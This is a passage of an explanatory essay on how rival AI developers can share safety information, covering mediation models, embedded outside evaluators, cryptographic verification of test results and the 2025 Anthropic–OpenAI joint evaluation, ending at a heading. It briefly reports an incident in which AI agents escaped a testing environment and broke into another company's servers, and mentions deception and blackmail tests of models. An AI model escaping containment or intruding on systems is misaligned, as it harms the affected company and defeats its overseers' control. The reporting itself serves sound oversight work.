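| Sound | A 30, B 30 | A 15, B 25 | A 0, B 0 |
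| Flawed | A 10, B 0 | A 15, B 25 | A 0, B 30 |

If B believed whatever A told it, A would earn nothing by admitting a flaw and $10 million by hiding it. A would therefore always call the component sound, so B ignores the claim and uses both components. A then earns $15 million and B earns $25 million.

Suppose A reports to a mediator in confidence. If A reports a flaw, the mediator recommends that B use both components. If A reports that the component is sound, the mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend that B rely on that component or use both.

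When B hears "use both", the chance of a flaw is two thirds. Building its own component would then earn B $20 million on average, so it follows the advice and earns $25 million. If the component is flawed, A earns $15 million by admitting it and only $12.5 million on average by lying, so it tells the truth. If the component is sound, A earns $22.5 million on average by saying so. Both firms do better on average than without the mediator.

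The coin toss protects A when A admits a flaw. If the mediator always passed on good news, B would know that "use both" meant a flaw and would build its own component, and A would go back to lying. In this example the mediator can pass on good news at most 80 per cent of the time.

Myerson made the same point in a textbook, using the example of a messenger pigeon that gets lost half the time. In his general theory, a mediator privately asks each party for its information and then privately recommends an action to each. The mediator's plan is a mediated equilibrium if each party does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation when the others do the same. A trusted mediator can achieve anything the parties could by talking directly, and can sometimes do better.

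### Avoiding a costly race

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applies this idea to two countries that may fight over something they could divide. The model also fits two firms that could form a joint venture instead of racing for a $100 million prize. Suppose a race would waste $20 million. Each firm has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, is otherwise weak, and knows only its own strength. Two firms of equal strength would each expect $40 million from racing. If one were strong and the other weak, the strong firm would expect $60 million and the weak one $20 million.

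A strong firm that knows nothing about its rival expects $52 million from racing, so it refuses an equal split. If the firms can't communicate, the best fixed proposal gives one of them $60 million and the other $40 million. This avoids a race only when the firm offered $40 million is weak, which is 60 per cent of the time.

A mediator can raise that to 90 per cent by asking each firm for its strength in private and following this plan:

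| What the firms report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes $60 million for the strong firm three quarters of the time, and otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split three eighths of the time, and otherwise ends the talks, so the firms race |

Because the mediator may end the talks when both firms claim to be strong, a weak firm gains nothing by lying. It expects $47 million whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, since a false claim gets it more against a weak rival but risks a race against a strong one. If the mediator always proposed an equal split when both firms claimed to be strong, a weak firm that lied would expect $54.5 million.

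The mediator must also sometimes hide that a firm is weak. When the mediator offers a strong firm an equal split under this plan, the firm's rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. Racing would bring the firm $40 million against a strong rival or $60 million against a weak one, an average of $50 million, so it is willing to accept. If it knew that its rival was weak, it would race.

When the firms tell each other their strength directly, a strong firm insists on $60 million whenever its rival admits weakness. A weak firm then loses more by admitting weakness, so talks between two firms that claim to be strong must fail more often to deter lying. They fail five times in six instead of five times in eight, and the chance of avoiding a race is about 87 per cent. Talking directly achieves most of what a mediator could in this example.

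An arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions would do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would always give a strong firm $57.5 million against a weak one, which the strong firm would refuse if it were free to race. The mediator can't impose that figure, but it mixes offers of $60 million and $50 million that average $57.5 million, and a strong firm accepts both. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediation and arbitration are equally good at avoiding conflict throughout their model.

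Whether a mediator improves on direct talk depends on two numbers. One is λ, the odds that a firm is strong, which are 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, in the example. The other is

γ = (a strong firm's gain from racing a weak rival instead of splitting equally) / (its loss from racing a strong rival instead of splitting equally).

An equal split always works if λ is at least γ. When λ is smaller, the mediator does better than direct talk if λ is more than half of γ or if γ is below 1. In the example, γ is 10/10, or 1, so the mediator helps only when the chance that a firm is strong is between one third and one half. If racing were more wasteful, γ would be below 1 and the mediator would help whenever an equal split alone would fail. The mediator would then sometimes give two weak firms unequal shares, to keep a strong firm that pretended to be weak from learning for certain that its rival was weak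 and then racing against it.

The comparison with direct talk assumes the firms exchange messages simultaneously. Hörner and colleagues tried richer conversations and still found the mediator better, but they have not proved that this holds for every possible conversation.

A real mediator may find the plan hard to follow, because it requires the mediator to end talks that it knows could succeed. Two strong firms would both accept an equal split, and a mediator that wanted to report an agreement would be tempted to propose one. According to Hörner and colleagues, a mediator that cannot commit to ending talks is no more effective than direct talk. An arbitrator without that commitment is worse, because the parties would not agree to take part.

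### When the mediator knows only what the firms say

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They study disputes in which each side is unsure how much fighting would harm the other, how determined it is, or how much it values the prize. If a mediator learns about these things only from the two sides, any outcome it brings about is one they could have reached by themselves. This is true whatever the mediator wants, however many meetings it holds, and whether it meets the sides together or separately.

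In a version of their example with firms, A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a $100 million race that would cost it $10 million. The race would cost B either $10 million or $50 million, with equal probability, and only B knows which. B therefore expects to make $50 million from racing if its cost is low and $10 million if its cost is high. As in the earlier joint-venture example, the uninformed firm, here A, does best to make the low offer. Offering B $10 million brings A $60 million on average, compared with $50 million from offering B $50 million, which B would always accept. B rejects the low offer half the time, and the firms then race.

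A mediator cannot prevent this by asking B to report its cost. If one report made the $50 million offer more likely, B would make that report whatever its true cost was.

The two papers differ because they assume different kinds of private information. In *Mediation and Peace*, a rival's strength affects what a firm would get from racing, so a strong firm that is unsure of its rival's strength may accept an offer it would refuse if it knew the truth. In Fey and Ramsay's setting, B's cost does not affect what A would get from a race, so the mediator's main tool, keeping A uncertain about B, cannot make racing less attractive to A. A mediator might therefore help two AI developers that are unsure who is ahead, but not two that are unsure how patient each other's investors are.

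Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states. Mediators who only carried information, and had no independent source of it, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Dixon had earlier found in the same data that mediation promoted peaceful settlements, but that analysis grouped these mediators with others, including some who could threaten or reward the parties. The data are also hard to interpret because governments choose which disputes to mediate.

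A mediator with its own information can change the outcome. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan for the American government during their 1990 crisis. He showed both sides American intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would benefit from war.

Such a mediator still has to be believed, and Kydd (2003) found that some bias can help. Suppose the mediator in the last example knows B's cost and advises A. A mediator that wants only to prevent a race will always say that B's cost is low, because A then makes the offer that B is certain to accept. A therefore ignores the advice. If the mediator also wants A to do well, it has a reason to tell A when B's cost is high, because A could then keep $90 million. A can therefore believe the mediator when it says that B's cost is low. As Fey and Ramsay describe Kydd's result, the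 mediator needs enough bias but not too much.

A common tester has an advantage over a mediator that relies on what the firms say, because it can measure the products itself. It would still have to persuade B that a warning was genuine, and by Kydd's argument B might find the warning more convincing if the tester was known to want B to launch on time.

These models assume that each side knows its own position from the start. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) study a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each learn privately what a settlement is worth to it and proposing terms along the way. They find that this procedure always allows an efficient settlement, whereas a single round of mediation does not. Two firms that do not yet know what a joint test would be worth to them might benefit from such a mediator.

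### Returning only the average

Trade associations have long acted as simpler mediators. Members send in their figures, and the association returns only a total or an average. When all the firms face the same uncertain demand and have equally accurate signals, as in Kirby's model, the average is as informative about demand as the individual signals. The average is much less useful for catching a rival that gives secret discounts. If one of ten equally large firms cuts its price by 10 per cent, the average falls by 1 per cent and the others cannot tell which firm was responsible.

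An average hides little in a small group. If there are only two members, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. In 1996 the American competition authorities said they would normally not challenge exchanges of price and cost data in health care if a third party managed the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five providers, none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023 because they had come to doubt that such conditions were enough to prevent harm to competition.

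The American aviation industry shares safety data through a mediator, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines' regulator, launched a programme with them called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE holds the programme's data. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft, such as speed, altitude and control settings, and reports from pilots and other staff about mistakes and hazards. MITRE combines these with other records, including radar tracks and weather.

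The programme studies particular hazards and calculates industry-wide rates for events such as unstable approaches to landing. An airline can compare its own rate with the industry's but can't see another airline's rate. The FAA receives the combined findings and has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines or their staff. A board drawn from government and industry decides what MITRE may study.

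These rules remove much of the reason to hide a bad result. If nine firms average 50 on a safety test and a tenth scores 12, including its score lowers the published average only to 46.2. But the rules also prevent unraveling, because a firm that scored 95 gets no credit for it and customers can't tell it from the firm that scored 12. ASIAS therefore helps airlines find shared hazards but doesn't help passengers choose an airline.

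AI developers would find it harder than airlines to stay anonymous. More than 40 airlines joined ASIAS, many of them flying the same types of aircraft, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If three developers pooled their scores, one that scored 80 and saw an average of 60 would know that the other two averaged 50. A description of how a model failed might also be enough to identify its maker.

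### What AI companies let evaluators see and publish

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators mediate mainly between a company and the public, but competitors read their reports too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

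The two sides first had to agree on who would control those conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. One difficulty, a source told Reuters, was that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is.

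Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR and three other organisations. One of these, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers and described its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

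| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed questions, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
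| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the evaluators like colleagues | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
| Veto | None over findings about risks, incidents and practices | None over conclusions, but OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

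Anthropic and OpenAI each give different evaluators different rights. Anthropic has three tiers, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

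OpenAI also wants time to fix what evaluators find before they publish, according to the principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense when a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw. But if another developer's model has the same flaw, the delay also keeps that developer from learning about it. METR had asked developers for timely publication the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

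An evaluator's right to disclose that something is missing may matter as much as its access to information. In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm can hide a low score because its audience can't tell whether it has a score at all. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with one of Anthropic's redactions, without revealing what was removed. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also not allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers still have to decide how suspicious to be, since a redaction could hide a trade secret or strong evidence of danger.

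METR had already shown that it would criticise a company that gave it confidential material. After seeing non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research.

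Many researchers objected that OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

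Access is also of limited use without enough time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and another researcher who investigated the incident had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

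METR now works with both companies, so each has to trust it not to pass secrets to the other. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share architectural details when the reason is strong enough. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. These barriers protect Anthropic's know-how, but they may make it harder for METR to notice that two companies have the same problem.

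### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator learns some of what it knows from employees, who must judge what they are allowed to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, gives both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

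Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. In an open letter, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers warned in the letter that the company's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

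In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter had disclosed. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

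OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who are unsure where the limits are may tell evaluators less. If an employee thinks a useful conversation with an evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of costing them a job worth $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000. The employee bears all of that cost, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Clear written permission would remove most of it. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives that permission to the people on it, but may make the risk seem greater to everyone else.

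### Government institutes

A government institute can also mediate between companies, and it may have its own expertise and intelligence. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, both since renamed, should share with similar institutes abroad. She warns that AI companies that are not legally required to provide information may withhold it if an institute shares it too widely. Even an institute with legal powers could struggle to get the information it needs, because it may not know what to ask for.

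Thurnherr suggests sorting information by how much harm a leak would do. Institutes could freely share standards for testing and managing risk, and definitions of what counts as an incident. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and test results from after a model goes on sale. By default, they should not share pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, or proprietary information with the network, though they might share some of this with a trusted ally.

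The results that institutes would hold back are often the ones most useful to a competitor. If A's unreleased model fails a test, B could check its own model for the same flaw before launching it. If B learns of the failure only after A's model goes on sale, B's model may already be on sale too.

A mediator that passes on more of the reports it receives can leave competitors no better informed, because firms may then report fewer flaws. Suppose a firm that reports a flaw to an institute gets advice worth $4 million, but loses between $0 and $40 million if the report reaches its rivals, with every amount equally likely. Each firm knows how much it would lose, and reports only if the advice is worth more than that loss multiplied by the chance that the institute passes the report on.

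| Chance that the institute passes a report on | Flaws that firms report | Flaws that rivals learn about |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the institute passes on more than 10 per cent of reports, rivals gain nothing from the additional sharing because firms report fewer flaws, and the institute learns less. The exact pattern depends on how the costs of reporting are distributed. An institute could improve the outcome by passing on a warning about the flaw without naming the firm or describing its model, which would reduce the cost of reporting. It could also make its advice more valuable. If the advice were worth $20 million instead of $4 million, firms would report every flaw even if the institute passed on half the reports.

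## Sharing a test result without revealing the rest

A mediator can keep a firm's method from its rivals, but the mediator still sees the firm's data. Cryptography and specially built chips can remove much of that exposure. Four tools are useful for joint testing:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the firms must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | One firm's result | A code that fixes the result but hides it until the firm opens it | Nobody, if the code is too hard to break |
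| Secure multiparty computation | Private figures from several firms | An agreed answer, such as a total | In many systems, certain participants not to pool what they hold |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A private model and a test | A score, with proof that the model reached it | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
| Secure enclave | One firm's model and another's test | The test result | The chip maker and the computer's owner not to collude |

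### Fixing a result in advance

If A and B exchange scores that neither can check, whichever firm goes second can change its score after seeing the other's. A commitment prevents this. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, compare it to a sealed envelope. A combines its score with a long random number and sends B the resulting code. Later A reveals the score and the random number, and B checks that they produce the same code.

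The scheme must be hiding, so that B can't work out the score from the code, and binding, so that A can't open the code as a different score. The random number hides the score, because without it B could calculate the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

A commitment doesn't force A to open the envelope. In a game that Halpern and colleagues describe, a player who destroys the envelope automatically loses, and firms would need a similar penalty. A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate, because A can run the test ten times and commit to the best result, or invent one.

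### Calculating with secret scores

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which was richer without revealing their wealth. Secure multiparty computation solves this problem and many like it. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes the usual method. Each participant splits its figure into pieces that look like random noise and gives them to different parties, who calculate with the pieces and reconstruct only the final answer.

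Suppose A and B want to know only whether either product is dangerous, which they define as a score below 30. They can use a technique called oblivious transfer, which works like a pair of locked boxes:

1. B makes two digital locks, one for a box labelled "B is safe" and one for a box labelled "B is dangerous". The mathematics lets B have a key to only one of them, and B chooses the one with the true label. A can't tell which key B has.
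2. A puts an answer in each box. In the "B is dangerous" box, the answer is always "yes". In the "B is safe" box, it is "yes" if A's product is dangerous and "no" if it isn't.
3. A locks both boxes and sends them to B, which opens the one it can.
4. B tells A the answer.

If B's product is dangerous, B gets a "yes" whatever A's result and learns nothing about A. But if B's product is safe, B can infer from a "yes" that A's is dangerous. No protocol can prevent this, because B needs only the answer and its own result to work it out. With five firms, a safe firm that got a "yes" would know only that at least one of the other four had a dangerous product.

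The steps also assume that B is honest. If B's product is dangerous, B could choose the "B is safe" key, find out whether A's product is dangerous, and then tell A whatever it liked. Cryptographers call participants "honest but curious" if they follow the steps but study everything they receive. Competitors may not even follow the steps. A common tester could sign each score, and each firm could then prove that it had used the signed score.

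This method adds very little calculation for two scores, but it makes running a whole language model much slower. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that much of the added time comes from messages between the parties.

### What the answer gives away

Even a perfect secret calculation reveals its answer. Suppose A scored 70 out of 100 and learns only whether B scored higher. Before the comparison, A's best guess of B's score is 50. The guess rises to 85, halfway between 70 and 100, if B scored higher, and falls to 35 if B scored lower. If A can repeat the comparison with numbers of its choice, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number score. The firms therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as protect each calculation.

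One well-chosen question can still give B the full benefit of knowing A's exact score. In the example of the $40 million protection, B needs to know only whether A's score is at least 60. The answer lets B make the right choice every time and is worth the full $8 million. If the firms set the threshold at 30 instead, the answer is worth only $3.5 million to B. But asking about 60 may reveal what B's protection costs.

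Adding noise protects A further but makes the answer less valuable to B. Suppose the system deliberately gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A "yes" at the threshold of 60 then raises B's estimate of A's score to 63 instead of 80, and a "no" lowers it to 39 instead of 30. The answer is now worth only $1.5 million to B. The system must also give the same answer each time B repeats a question, or B could ask many times and average out the errors.

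An average of many firms' scores hides each one, but comparing the averages from before and after a firm joins can reveal the newcomer's score. If ten firms average 50 and the average falls to 47 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer must have scored 17, provided the others' scores haven't changed. Adding random noise of up to 1 point to each published average could throw this calculation off by up to 21 points, so the newcomer might have scored anything from 0 to 38. With only two firms, the same noise would give little protection, since each could still work out the other's score to within 2 points. A small group therefore needs more noise to get the same protection, which makes its published average less accurate.

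### Measuring the wage gap in Boston

Employers in Boston have used secure computation for about a decade. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps from real payrolls, but Lapets and colleagues report that at first no third party would risk receiving the raw data. Researchers at Boston University built a system that measures the gaps without anyone having to receive that data.

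Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the method. Each employer adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals and sends the result to the university. It sends the random numbers to a separate organisation, which adds up those from all the employers and gives the university only the sum. Suppose three employers pay 50, 70 and 90 million dollars and add random numbers of 900, 400 and 700 million. The university receives 950, 470 and 790 million, which add up to 2,210 million. It subtracts the random numbers' sum of 2,000 million and gets the total pay of $210 million.

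The university and the other organisation could recover every employer's figures by comparing what they held. Lapets and colleagues consider the design suitable when neither has a reason to do so. Two rivals could use it if they found two such organisations, but they would also need more participants, because with only two firms, each could work out the other's figure from the total or average.

The first report, in 2016, covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. By 2021 there were 134 companies and 156,000 employees. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives the latest figures, from 101 organisations and 125,000 employee records, about 11 per cent of the area's employees. For each dollar men earned, women earned 21 cents less in 2023 and 12 cents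 less in 2025. Men's pay fell while women's stayed fairly stable. Since employers volunteer, some of the change may reflect which ones took part.

The council also limits what the answer reveals. *Gender wage gap decreases by 43% in Greater Boston, but it's complicated* (2025), a Boston.com story, reports that the analysis covers only industries with five or more companies.

Hiding the data makes mistakes hard to correct. If one employer enters a wrong figure, the total is wrong and nobody can look through the entries to find out why. When nine companies used a version of the system to measure their spending with minority-owned businesses, at least one ran into the system's limit of about 4.3 billion for a single entry. A safety exchange would have the same difficulty correcting a wrong score, whether a firm entered it by accident or on purpose.

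### Proving that a model reached a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A could publish a commitment to its model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and later prove that the model with those weights scored 70 on a public test. B could check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated such proofs on a range of real models.

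Proofs have long been too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are much faster relative to model size. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reported proving 4,096 tokens (word fragments) from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. This is still over 40 times as long as running the model. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64 and take one chip about 26 hours.

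However, Solberg's system is not zero-knowledge and would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 such tests. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. On one chip, it proves about 111 tokens a second, in passages of 1,024 tokens. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal system needs to process the same input.

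*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a much faster check. The method makes a fixed record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of it, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds. But the revealed part includes some of the model's weights, so the method suits a firm that worries more about cheating than about secrecy.

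Most of these proofs also cover a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's main example, the simplified model's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. For two other models, the simplified version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test. The two versions would therefore probably get similar overall scores, but they might differ on a rare dangerous answer.

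Song proposes checking random samples of the computation the firm ran. At the default settings, a firm could skip just under half of the work on every response without failing the check. Stricter settings catch smaller cheats but need more samples. Song also points out that if some honest responses can't be proved, the failures leak information about what happened inside the model.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

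With a secure enclave, B can run its own secret test on A's secret model. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use one:

1. One firm rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with software that both have agreed on.
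2. The chip produces a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each firm checks the signature and the fingerprint.
3. A uploads its model and the code that runs it, and B uploads its questions and scoring code.
4. Each firm reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out. The software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
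5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever firms they have chosen, and shuts down.

In joint testing, this would hide A's method from B's testers, so A would not have to rely on a promise not to copy it. It would hide B's questions from A as well, so A could not train its product to pass them. The enclave could also test both products and report only whether either was dangerous.

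The first trial between two organisations was very small. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tried the method in 2024, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on and approving the calculation.

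The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluation institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's answers.

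An enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, far less than a zero-knowledge proof. As in 2024, the slowest part was getting people to review code and agree on legal terms. The larger weakness was how much the evaluators had to trust Google, which owned the model, provided the cloud computers, and ran the service that signed and verified the software's fingerprint. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite for inspection, which AVERI knew when it accepted the arrangement. Two competitors would probably want a cloud provider that neither of them owned. The largest models would also need many connected enclaves, which the pilots didn't test.

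### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular result, but A may sell a different model. It could test a cautious version and release a less cautious one, or switch to a cheaper one when demand is high. If A commits to the tested weights, customers still need a way to check that the product uses them. Solberg and Song are both trying to provide one, using proofs for individual responses. Song notes that even these proofs show only that the firm has a valid record of the computation, and don't identify the machine that did the work.

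The test may also be poor. If a product that passes has only an 80 per cent chance of being safe, as in the earlier example of repeated testing, even a flawless proof that it passed doesn't raise that chance. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the questions.

A proof also doesn't show how many other models A tried. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. A could likewise produce valid proofs for 27 models and share only the best result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. This would make it harder for A to test only at a convenient moment, though B would still need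 to know about every model A was training.

### Who decides what to withhold

These tools can enforce an agreement about what to keep secret, but someone has to decide what the agreement covers. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, meant to protect both trade secrets and information that could help people cause harm. The last column shows how A might use them.

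| Level | What the researcher releases | What A might release this way |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where legal, the testing procedure and overall results | Its score and how the test worked |
| L1: public with redactions | The same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and a record of why | A test report without the questions that produced dangerous answers |
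| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | The dangerous answers, for an evaluator |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it, with the rest to follow when the risk falls | Details of a flaw that A has not yet fixed |

The evidence researchers need to provide depends on what they claim. For early ideas, they need only label guesses clearly, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If they claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe, they need an independent team to repeat the work or try to break it. Claims used to justify releasing a product must meet all eight of Navaie's principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

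A committee would approve each restriction and record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, which level of restriction applied, and when to reconsider. A public log would name the committee's members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge a restriction before a second committee, at least half of whose members had not served on the first.

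The log would make A's silence more informative. In Dye's model, a firm that withholds a test result can pass for one that never ran the test, but A could not do so if the log showed that it had withheld a result. A could still leave a result out of the log, however, and its own safety team could replace the outside expert on the committee when the relevant knowledge was proprietary. The committee would still need a named outside reviewer for major safety claims.

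There is little evidence yet on how the scheme would work between competitors. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none whose central claim cited an independent check. In a separate exercise, reviewers who scored eight papers against the principles largely agreed. This suggests that people can apply the principles consistently, but it isn't evidence that a firm with a bad result would follow them.

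## Joint safety testing among AI developers

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes what Anthropic found in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) describes what it found in Anthropic's.

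### How the companies tested each other

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

All six models were already on sale. The testers used each company's public API, which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive its answers, so they tested the models rather than products such as ChatGPT, which add instructions and filters. Both companies relaxed some safety filters around their models that would have blocked parts of the tests.

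Anthropic left o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, out of its tests because its testing software did not work with the interface o3-pro needed. It also left out every test that relies on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI seems to have been able to see more of this reasoning, since it published long passages of Opus 4's. OpenAI may therefore have learned more than Anthropic did from the same kind of access.

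Anthropic and OpenAI mostly used tests they had already built for their own models. Anthropic's main software gave models their tools in a plain-text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI had developed almost all its deception tests against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail test around Claude's known faults. A test that a company builds to catch its own model's weaknesses may miss those of a rival's model, so a good score by the rival's model is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

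### What they found

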